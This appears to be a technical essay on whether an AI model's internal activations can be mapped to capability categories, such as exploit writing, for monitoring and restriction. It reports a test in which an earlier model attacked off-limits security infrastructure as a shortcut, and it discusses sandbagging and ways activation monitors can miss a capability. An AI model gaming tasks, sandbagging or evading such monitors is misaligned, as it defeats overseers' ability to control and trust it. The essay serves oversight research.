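# Mapping a model's internal states onto capability categories

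## What overseeing a model by capability requires

Capability-level oversight means monitoring or restricting an AI model's abilities across all the tasks that use them. These abilities include summarising a document and writing an exploit, which is code that turns a software flaw into unauthorised access or control. It is more common to check one application at a time or screen individual outputs. The models here are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that take in text and produce more of it piece by piece. People use them for many jobs that nobody had listed when the developers trained them.

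Oversight by capability has so far relied mostly on a model's outputs. A more ambitious version would identify which capability a model is using from the numbers it computes while producing an answer. This requires a mapping from those numbers to categories that people recognise, and it isn't clear that one exists. Training adjusts a network until it predicts text well and scores well on tasks, but doesn't require summarising and translating to occupy separate parts of the network or produce distinct patterns in those numbers.

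### A proposal from medicine

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, start from how hospitals monitor older machine-learning tools. A sepsis predictor learns one task from one population's records. Its accuracy falls as patients change over the years, and staff watch for that decline. A general LLM is not trained for a particular clinical task or on a particular hospital's patients, so it has no single training population to drift away from, though its performance still varies with prompts, settings and the age of its knowledge. The list of tasks also keeps growing, which makes it impractical to monitor each one separately.

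Kellogg and colleagues would therefore group tasks by shared capability into eight families: summarisation, information extraction, classification, decision support and question answering, simplification, translation, information retrieval, and safety guardrails (such as using one model to check another's output for errors).

In their main example, which is hypothetical, a hospital uses one LLM to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from recorded clinic visits, and write discharge instructions for patients. Reviewers occasionally flag missing information in each task, but too rarely to reveal a trend in any one of them. When the hospital pools the flags from all three, it finds that the omissions happen when the input exceeds a certain length. Adding a step that shortens the input then fixes all three workflows.

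An invented example shows why pooling helps. Suppose each task produces 300 documents a month and 1% normally have an omission, so reviewers expect 3 per task, give or take about 1.7 by chance. If the true rate doubles, they would typically find 6 in a task, which is 1.7 standard deviations above normal and easy to dismiss. Across three tasks, or 900 documents, they would expect 9, give or take 3, and typically find 18, which is three standard deviations above normal and much harder to attribute to chance.

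All of this relies on the model's outputs. The proposed metrics include the share of factual errors that experts find in sampled documents, scores from a second LLM acting as judge, and how much clinicians edit a draft. Kellogg and colleagues justify the grouping by assuming that LLMs have "overlapping internal capabilities" that many tasks reuse. They offer no evidence from inside a model, though they may not need any for their purpose. Pooling would expose the long-input fault even if the model used quite different internal processes for the three tasks, since the tasks might share only their long inputs. The same fault could also appear in information extraction, in which case "summarisation" would be the wrong category for it.

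*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability by a model's outputs, as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. One failed item does not show that a capability is missing, because the cause may be ambiguous wording or a mistake in parsing the answer. Since this definition covers only behaviour, inferring capabilities from a model's internal states requires the further assumption that the regularity in behaviour has a matching regularity in the computation.

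### Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI developers already attach rules to capabilities, mainly out of concern about catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

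In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human intervention. Zero-day exploits use flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

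The threshold has had practical effects. In August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level, and that the company had paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first model at that level. OpenAI released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was by then revising the rules themselves.

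The evidence for the designation was again behavioural. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra used two previously unreported flaws. Outside the benchmarks, experts watched it break out of a hardened browser's sandbox and run commands on the host machine.

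Success of this kind shows that a model can do something, but it is harder to show that a model cannot. Anthropic (2026), which has its own thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research, wrote in February that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". A reliable way to read a model's capabilities from its internal states would help here. OpenAI already runs classifiers on internal activations to catch cyber abuse.

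### The parts of a model

An LLM first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, commonly dozens of them. Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, a design in which each layer reads the running list for a token, computes something from it and adds the result back. That running list is the residual stream. If $x_\ell$ is the residual stream for one token as it enters layer $\ell$, then

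$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m_\ell$ from its neurons. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. A neuron computes a single number from the stream, and the size of that number sets how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern back in. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every possible next token.

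An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. Activations change with every input, while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is an arrow $v$ in that space, here of length 1, and the dot product $x \cdot v$ measures how far the activation $x$ extends along it. A feature is a pattern in activations, usually a direction, that researchers propose as one meaningful unit, such as "this text is in French". Features need not correspond to single neurons, and a model may have more features than dimensions, which makes them overlap. This overlap is called superposition.

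Two common tools for finding features are probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations, such as those from French and non-French text. The simplest kind computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the activation and $w$ and $b$ are learned, and a result above zero counts as a yes. An SAE is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People then try to work out what each feature stands for.

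Researchers can also interfere with the computation. Ablation switches off part of the model, such as a neuron or a head, to see what the model can no longer do. To ablate a direction, they subtract the activation's component along it:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

Steering instead adds a direction $v$ to the activation $x$, giving $x' = x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A researcher might run the model on a program with a security flaw and on the same program with the flaw repaired, copy one layer's activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the output now describes a flaw in the repaired program.

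### What a capability is

A capability is something a model can do when suitably prompted, whether or not it is doing it now. It is easy to confuse with three related concepts.

A topic is what a text is about. A newspaper story on a data breach is about computer security, but a model can summarise it without being able to write exploits. A behaviour is what a model does on a given occasion, such as refusing a request. A propensity is how readily a model does something when it has the chance. OpenAI names "ability and propensity" separately when describing models that might undermine their own safeguards.

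A model can be more able to attack than another model and less likely to do it. OpenAI set difficult exploit-writing tasks in an environment where models could take a tempting shortcut by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for the off-limits targets in 56% of tests. Astra never did, although it is much better at writing exploits. The conditions were artificial and the usual cyber safeguards were off, but the results are enough to show that a signal for "likely to attack" would rank the two models differently from a signal for "able to attack".

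*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that, roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X whenever it "tried". An output counts as an attempt at X when the best explanation of it is that it is directed at X, which doesn't imply that the model has a will. More exactly, a model has the capability if there is some set of background conditions, such as a style of prompt or a way of sampling the output, under which its attempts succeed reliably across test questions.

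They offer a behavioural test for whether a model is attempting X. Its output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. For example, if a model that answers 57 to 23 + 34 is adding, it should give a different answer to 24 + 34 and the same answer to "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to print 57 whatever the question also gets 23 + 34 right, but it fails the first half of the test because it still prints 57 for 24 + 34.

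Coincidences like this occur in real evaluations. Harding and Sharadin cite an experiment by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words, and its performance dropped on examples designed so that those rules gave the wrong answer.

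On this account, a perfect output filter masks a model's capability but does not remove it. Training a model to refuse mostly lowers how often it tries, and leaves its success rate when it does try about the same. A model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could ever make it try is a problem for the account. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin sketch a fix, which is to ask whether any action practically available to the model would lead to X.

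Behaviour alone may not show what an output was directed at, and they suggest that finding out may require examining and intervening on a model's internal representations.

### Three things a signal might show

Suppose researchers label a pattern in a model's activations "exploit writing". The pattern might track the capability a request calls for, the capability the model is using, or a capability it has but isn't using. These are easy to confuse because they coincide on many ordinary inputs, but they differ in the cases below.

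| Situation | Request calls for exploit writing | Exploit writing in use | Model possesses the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable model writes the exploit a user asked for | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A capable model refuses the same request | Yes | No, or only in part | Yes |
| A capable model, told to make a program pass its tests, breaks into the test server | No | Yes | Yes |
| A capable model writes a poem | No | No | Yes |
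| A weak model attempts an exploit and produces code that does nothing | Yes | Attempted | No |

A signal that tracks which capability a request calls for can appear while the model is still reading, and it will appear even if the model then refuses. That makes it useful for screening users. It would not detect the break-in at the test server, because nothing in the request pointed to an attack.

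A signal that the capability is in use would reveal the break-in. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, it probably indicates something closer to an attempt than to a success. The weak model's useless code may well come from activations much like those behind a working exploit, and whether the exploit works depends partly on the target.

Unlike the others, possession of a capability depends on the weights, so for any one model it has the same value on every input. A probe trained on a single model therefore has no contrasting examples to learn from. Researchers would have to compare models that have the capability with models that lack it, or prompt the model until it uses the capability and read the signal then. This is a problem for the companies' frameworks, because their thresholds concern possession.

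The hard case is sandbagging, where a model performs worse in an evaluation than it would if it were trying. OpenAI lists it as a research category. The output of a model that deliberately writes a broken exploit looks just like that of the weak model in the table, so an internal signal would be most useful if it could distinguish the two.

### Four tests

A proposed signal for exploit writing might be a direction $v$ in a middle layer. A monitor flags the model as writing an exploit when $x \cdot v$ exceeds a cut-off, where $x$ is the layer's activation. Four tests help determine whether to trust the flag.

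The signal is **decodable** if a classifier can predict the category from activations in new data. Researchers collect activations while the model writes exploits and while it writes ordinary code, fit a probe to some of them, and test it on the rest. The result depends greatly on how much the test data differ from the training data. A probe fitted to attacks on web browsers should be tested on attacks on operating systems, in another programming language, using prompts written by someone else.

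The signal is **specific** if it tracks exploit writing rather than the topic, the wording or another capability. High accuracy on the first test does not guarantee this, because exploits and ordinary code differ in dozens of ways, including vocabulary. The signal should stay low while the model summarises a security bulletin or repairs the flaw that an exploit would use. It should still rise when a request for an exploit avoids every word associated with hacking. Harding and Sharadin's test for attempts applies almost unchanged: the signal should move when, and only when, something that matters to the capability is altered.

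The **causal** test asks whether changing the signal changes how well the model performs. A probe can pick up information that the model computes but never uses, so researchers ablate $v$ and ask the model for exploits again. If the model refuses more often, they have altered a propensity. If all its code stops working, they have damaged something general. They want the model to keep attempting exploits but fail more often, while its ordinary programming stays as good as before.

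Finally, the signal is **complete** if its absence means that the capability is not in use. Specificity limits false alarms, while completeness limits misses:

$$P(\text{signal} \mid \text{not in use}) \approx 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{no signal} \mid \text{in use}) \approx 0$$

Treating the absence of an alert as reassurance relies on the second condition, which is much harder to establish than the first. The model might write an exploit in fragments over a long session, or use a method that the labelled examples never included, and testers can check only the methods they think of. Causal evidence helps somewhat. If ablating $v$ ruins exploit writing by every method anyone has tried, the capability may depend on $v$, and low activation along $v$ is then some evidence that the model isn't writing an exploit.

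### One category or several

A mapping to capability categories could be a partition, which puts every activation in exactly one category, or a set of overlapping labels, with a separate yes or no for each category. With eight categories, a partition allows eight possible results for each activation, while overlapping labels allow $2^8 = 256$, including the case where no category applies.

In their medical proposal, Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks engage several capabilities at once, and they list medical coding under both information extraction and classification. They give discharge instructions as an example of simplification but treat them as summarisation in their worked illustration. This shows only that capabilities overlap within a task, which lasts for hundreds of tokens. A model could still be in one state at a time, retrieving a fact at one token and phrasing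 it at the next. Finding out whether it is requires looking at its activations.

Overlapping labels would be enough for monitoring, because a monitor can detect exploit writing without detecting whether the model is also translating. Restricting a capability requires more, because writing an exploit and writing the patch that defeats it both depend on reading code closely enough to find the flaw. If the two share most of their internal mechanisms, ablating one will damage the other, even if a probe can label them cleanly. OpenAI handles this conflict from outside the model, by limiting Astra's most advanced cybersecurity work at first to a small group of testers and then widening access for defenders.

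## Theory on whether activations divide into capabilities

A mapping from activations to capabilities would be easiest to find if a model consisted of separate units, each with a recognisable function. Training doesn't guarantee this, but three well-known theories predict something like it. The units are directions in activation space in the first theory, pieces of computation that a network either has or lacks in the second, and skills that a reader needs to understand a text in the third.

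### The case for discrete units

The linear representation hypothesis is the theory about directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split it into two claims. Decomposability means that an activation breaks down into features, each with a meaning that doesn't depend on the others. Linearity means that every feature has its own direction, and that the activation is the sum of those directions:

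$$x = \sum_i z_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. Their main argument is that this format suits the machinery. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature with one dot product, while other formats would generally take several layers to unpack.

If exploit writing is such a feature, a simple probe should be able to read it, and adding its direction should strengthen it. Park and colleagues formalized the second idea, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates their definition. A direction represents a concept if adding it to the activation raises the probability that the output has that concept. The original definition also requires that the probabilities of unrelated concepts stay the same. These conditions resemble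 the causal and specific tests, but they don't test how good the output is. A direction that makes code look more like an exploit could satisfy them without making the exploit work.

The hypothesis also does not specify which properties are features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as any function of the input text, such as whether it is a question. This definition covers the capability a request calls for. It is a worse fit for the capability the model uses, because two models can respond to the same text by different means.

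In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) assume that predicting text breaks down into many discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that a network learns the most useful quanta first. They also assume a power law in which the $k$-th most useful quantum is needed on a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. After a network has learned $n$ quanta, its remaining avoidable error is then proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, learning four times as many quanta would halve that error.

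The model explains how a network's average error can fall smoothly even though the network acquires each ability suddenly. Michaud and colleagues observed this on an artificial dataset made of many small puzzles. In a real language model, they grouped tokens by the weight changes that would improve each prediction. Some groups matched recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered list, but these are far narrower than "summarisation". The evidence for natural divisions is also fairly weak, since clustering algorithms return clusters even when the data have none, and theories without discrete units also predict smooth error curves. Even if the model is right, it mainly concerns which capabilities a network has, and doesn't predict what the network's activations look like when it uses one.

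Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, treat skills as properties of text. They assume that understanding a piece of text takes a random set of $k$ skills from a long list, and that a model's prediction error shows up as wrong answers to questions about the text. They combine these assumptions with the known relation between a model's scale and its error to predict that scaling up about tenfold lets a model handle combinations of $2k$ skills as well as it used to handle combinations of $k$. With 1,000 skills there are roughly $2 \times 10^{19}$ combinations of eight, more than any training text could contain, so a model that handles most of them must be combining skills in ways that did not appear in its training text.

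Arora and Goyal's theory favours overlapping labels over a partition, because every task draws on a set of skills. But it treats the network as a black box, so its predictions could all be correct even if the model's activations didn't separate one skill from another.

### Superposition, with three features in a plane

Suppose for the sake of argument that summarisation, translation and simplification are each a single feature. A model with three dimensions to spare could give each one its own perpendicular direction, and a reading of one would never disturb the others. With only two dimensions, the best it can do symmetrically is to space them 120 degrees apart:

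$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Each pair has a dot product of −0.5. A monitor that reads each capability by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction would get these results:

| Capabilities in use, with strength | Summarisation reading | Translation reading | Simplification reading |
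|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (1) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Summarisation (1), translation (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Summarisation (1), translation (0.5) | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| All three (1 each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one capability is in use, the monitor reads it correctly and can ignore the negative values. When two are in use, each reads only 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.75 misses both, even though it looks safe on single-capability examples. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 catches both, but it still misses translation in the next case, where summarisation completely hides a weaker use of it. In the last row, the three directions cancel, so a request to summarise a hospital stay in plain Spanish would produce the same activation as a request that used none of the three capabilities, and no decoder could tell them apart.

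Choosing the probe more carefully doesn't help much. Since $v_1 + v_2 + v_3 = 0$, any linear probe's readings on the three directions must sum to zero. If it reads 1 on summarisation, its readings on the other two must add up to −1.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks do arrange features this way. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them, using neurons that output zero when their input is negative. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Superposition helps when features rarely occur together, because they then seldom interfere. It works worst on tasks that use many capabilities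 at once, though training should discourage overlap between capabilities that often occur together.

Real models have far more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so one other active feature barely changes a reading. A hundred of them would shift it by about 0.16 if their effects had random signs, and by 1.6, more than the signal itself, if the signs all matched.

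Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a model needs to rule out this kind of failure. Suppose it stores $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. If any computation may be used to read the features, about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. If every feature must be readable by a linear probe, $k^2 \log m$ are enough, and the model needs at least about $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed in the first case and quadruples them in the second. In the construction that achieves $k^2 \log m$, the square comes from limiting interference. Keeping each dot product below $\varepsilon/k$ keeps the total interference from $k$ features below $\varepsilon$, and the number of dimensions this takes grows as $(k/\varepsilon)^2$. Adding a cut-off to the probe makes little difference to the number of dimensions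 needed.

Here $k$ counts every active feature, including those for topic, grammar and tone, so a monitor for only eight capabilities can still pick up interference from hundreds of other features. But these are worst-case bounds, and a model might represent an important capability with less interference than the average feature.

Garg and colleagues also show that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction in which the model stores it. The probe for "cat" must be nearly perpendicular to the stored direction for "happy", but the stored directions for "cat" and "happy" can overlap heavily. Researchers who ablate the direction their probe found may therefore leave much of the feature in place and disturb something else.

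Even the angles between features depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that for a representation with no special axes, such as word vectors, one can multiply everything by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the next set of weights. The model behaves identically, but the angles between its features are different. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they count as the same. A claim that two capabilities are related because their directions are close therefore needs a justification for measuring closeness that way. No such justification is needed to claim that a linear probe can read them. The cancellation in the plane doesn't need one either, since three vectors that sum to zero still do so after any linear change.

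### Features that need more than one direction

Some features need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it for calendar arithmetic. If Monday sits at angle 0 on a unit circle and each day adds 360/7 degrees, moving two days ahead is a rotation. A single direction can't capture this. For example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, 0.62, along the Monday direction, so telling them apart requires a second, perpendicular direction.

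Researchers disagree about whether this counts against linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite the work of Engels and colleagues as evidence that models encode some concepts non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the same features as linear but multi-dimensional, because the circle lies in a plane. They knew of no causal variable that a pretrained LLM stores in a truly non-linear way. Small recurrent networks can store variables this way. Csordás and colleagues trained some to repeat a sequence, and some of those networks used a vector's direction to encode the symbol and its size to encode the symbol's position.

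A capability could easily have several related forms, like the weekdays, rather than being simply on or off. Translation varies by source and target language, and exploit writing varies by type of flaw and target system. If so, a probe for a single direction in activation space might be incomplete, detecting some forms of the capability and missing others, and testing on familiar forms wouldn't reveal this. Richer descriptions of activation space, such as the local regions that *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fits to it, allow for this variation. They also make the map more flexible, which creates a different problem.

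### Why the map cannot be too flexible

To check that a map reflects what a model computes, researchers often use activation patching on just part of an activation. For example, one algorithm for two-digit addition adds the ones digits, works out whether to carry, and then adds the tens digits and any carry. If a model uses this algorithm, its activation for 27 + 64 should contain a carry signal. Replacing that signal with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. If all such swaps affect the model's answers just as they affect the algorithm's, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

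The carry signal need not occupy particular neurons, so researchers train an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They swap a few of these coordinates and convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. If $\phi$ can only rotate the space, they are searching for directions, in line with the linear hypothesis.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved, under five assumptions, that if $\phi$ is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that performs the task. Passing therefore does not show which algorithm the network uses.

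- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer gives two inputs the same activation.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

They argue that all five are reasonable for language models, although the shape of the output layer can break the third. Intuitively, if an activation retains the whole input, $\phi$ can use it to compute what the algorithm would output after the swap. It then only has to supply an activation that makes the network produce that output.

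Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice even without the last assumption. In one task, the model reads a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and it must name the recipient. Flexible maps, built from small neural networks, perfectly aligned an algorithm for this task with language models whose weights were still random. For a model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps approached a perfect score only when the model was fully trained.

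A large enough classifier used for capability monitoring could learn to recognise requests for exploits by itself, using the activations merely as a copy of the prompt. It might then do well even on activations from an untrained network. If the classifier is kept simple, its success depends more on what the model has computed, and so is better evidence about the model. But too tight a limit on complexity would miss capabilities that the model encodes in more complicated ways, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set the limit.

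Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense, but they deny that every such implementation explains anything. They think an explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces by judging sameness, the same algorithm should work for arrows once the child can tell up from down. A map contrived to fit particular examples won't generalise like this. The experiments partly support this view, since the alignment for the sentence task failed on names that were absent from the map's training data. However, flexible maps did generalise to unseen data of the same kind, so an ordinary split into training and test data isn't a sufficient test.

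Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions into a feature that passes the swapping test. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other steers the output, which may have nothing to do with that property. In the paper's deliberately absurd example, a map for a small language model made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

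The map works like a lever. It turns the difference between the two classes of input into a push along the steering direction, multiplied by some factor. The factor must be large enough to carry any activation across the steering threshold, but small enough that differences within a class don't carry one across by accident. Such a factor exists if

$$\frac{g}{s} > \frac{r + t}{2c}$$

Here $g$ is the smallest distance from any activation to a steering threshold, $s$ is the largest spread within a class, $r$ is the largest reading along the steering direction, and $t$ is the steering threshold. The two classes lie at least $2c$ apart along the direction that separates them. A similar theorem holds for pure rotations, under stricter conditions.

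The more worrying case is the carry signal, because researchers had taken it seriously as a description of how models add. Rotations failed to find it in Llama 3.1 8B, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues ablated the two dimensions the map had found, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that addition doesn't depend on the two dimensions, though the model might still use them when they are intact, since networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

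A false "exploit writing" feature could arise in the same way, by combining a direction that separates security text from other text with one that makes code fail. Swapping along the combined direction would change how well the model wrote exploits, so the feature would appear causal. Ablation and the position of ordinary activations are useful further checks. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In the false cases, the separating direction and the steering direction were at right angles.

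### Several explanations for one network

Another difficulty is that two conflicting maps can both pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network, and both algorithms fitted.

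As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation.

These results depend on fixed standards for a valid explanation, and on counting two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The networks were also tiny and mostly learned one function of two inputs, which leaves room for many explanations. Training a network on more functions at once reduced the number of explanations up to four functions, with no clear change beyond that. An LLM learns far more, but nobody has shown that this would reduce the number to one. Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

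They discuss one reply themselves, which is that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation predicts and controls behaviour. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. The reply seems mostly right for monitoring, because a hospital or an AI company needs a reliable signal, even if other signals would work too. But it is a problem if two maps agree on every tested input and then disagree on a new one, such as an unfamiliar kind of attack. The disagreement would at least be a sign that the test data were too narrow.

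Some differences between maps are harmless. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) considers concepts that each occupy a block of several coordinates, and identifies which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve their causal meaning. Researchers can make any invertible change within each block and then reorder the coordinates, provided that they keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Mixing blocks breaks the guarantee. Suppose two concepts are the binary values $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a new map replaces $x_1$ with $y_1$, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now requires setting $y_1$ to the current value of $x_2$, so changing the first concept depends on the second.

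The theorem suggests intervening on a whole block, since the individual directions inside it may be arbitrary. But it assumes that blocks already correspond to concepts, and doesn't show that a capability has a block. Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea only on small networks with synthetic data.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of LLM theory, describes a theorem that gives another reason to think linear signals aren't accidents of one training run. Under certain conditions, if models assign the same probabilities to every next token, a linear property holds in all of them or in none. Separately trained models never match exactly, so it is unclear how far this result extends to them.

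### What only experiments can answer

Theory can show what follows from an assumption and which tests are too weak to count as evidence. It has already shown that success with an unrestricted map does not count, and it limits how many active features linear probes are guaranteed to read. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that theorists should also formalise the assumptions behind interpretability and explain how mechanisms form during training. Such a theory might eventually predict when a network would benefit from keeping two capabilities separate.

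For now, researchers have to find out by experiment whether exploit writing or summarisation is a feature at all, how many features are active during a long task, and how much overlap there is between capabilities that people regard as distinct. The theory suggests that they should test a probe on tasks that combine capabilities in proportions absent from its training data, because interference may not show up on single-capability examples. They should also fit the same probe to a network with random weights. If it scores nearly as well there, it is probably recognising the prompt rather than anything the model has learned to do.

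## Probes trained on labelled examples

The most direct way to look for a capability signal is to choose the categories in advance, label some prompts, and train a simple classifier on the model's activations. These probes are good at recognising what a request calls for, but less good at predicting whether the model will respond correctly. Probes for either task often lose accuracy on data unlike their training data.

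### How a linear probe is built

Suppose researchers want to detect requests that need live information, such as today's share price. They collect several hundred prompts that need it and several hundred that don't, and run each one through the model without letting it answer. They usually save the activation at the last token of the prompt, which can contain information from the whole prompt because of attention. Since the model has not produced any output yet, the probe can't rely on the reply.

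Let $x_i$ be the activation for prompt $i$, and let the label $y_i$ be 1 for yes and −1 for no. Training finds the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the logistic loss. For a prompt whose true label is yes, a score of 3 adds 0.05 to the loss, a score of 0 adds 0.69, and a score of −3 adds 3.05. The second term penalises large weights, which matters because activations have many dimensions. With 1,600 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training data is no evidence that it has found a real pattern.

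Researchers often train one probe per layer, choose the one that does best on a validation set, and report its result on a separate test set. If they used the test set to choose the layer, they would be reporting the best of perhaps 32 attempts, and the result would probably be too high.

Some studies report accuracy and others report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC can overstate how well a probe would work as a monitor, because a monitor needs a specific cut-off and AUROC doesn't measure performance at any particular one.

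### What a query calls for

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested categories that they explicitly describe as capability requirements. Their scheme, TACIT, sorts requests to an AI agent with three yes/no questions:

- **Source:** does the request need information from outside the query and the model's own knowledge?
- **Transformation:** does it need calculation, comparison or other processing?
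- **World Effect:** does it change something, for example by making a booking?

The three yes-or-no answers combine into eight classes. A question about which club a footballer plays for now gets a yes on Source only, while a request for an agent to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest gets a yes on all three.

Choo and colleagues trained their probes on 1,600 queries, 200 per class. Half came from a collection based on existing benchmarks, with some AI-written additions. An AI model wrote the other half in sets of eight, one query per class, and each set shared a scenario such as a calendar or a bank account. The shared scenarios made it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the subject. The 920 test queries included 400 from five domains absent from the scenario training data, such as healthcare appointments, and 200 drawn mostly from other benchmarks.

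On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored 97.28% on Source, 97.28% on Transformation and 99.24% on World Effect. All three were right on 94.02% of queries. If errors on the three axes were independent, the expected figure would be

$$0.9728 \times 0.9728 \times 0.9924 \approx 0.939$$

which is almost exactly what happened. The probes made 25, 25 and 7 errors, and these 57 errors fell on 55 different queries, where independence predicts about 56. Errors this rare can't distinguish independence from a slight tendency to avoid each other. But if the same queries had defeated all three probes, joint accuracy would have been about 97%, so there was clearly no common pool of hard queries. Three separate yes/no readings were enough to recover the eight classes, which fits a map made of overlapping labels.

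The three weight vectors were also nearly perpendicular, with cosines within 0.03 of zero. This means little, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are about as close to perpendicular and these probes came from three different layers.

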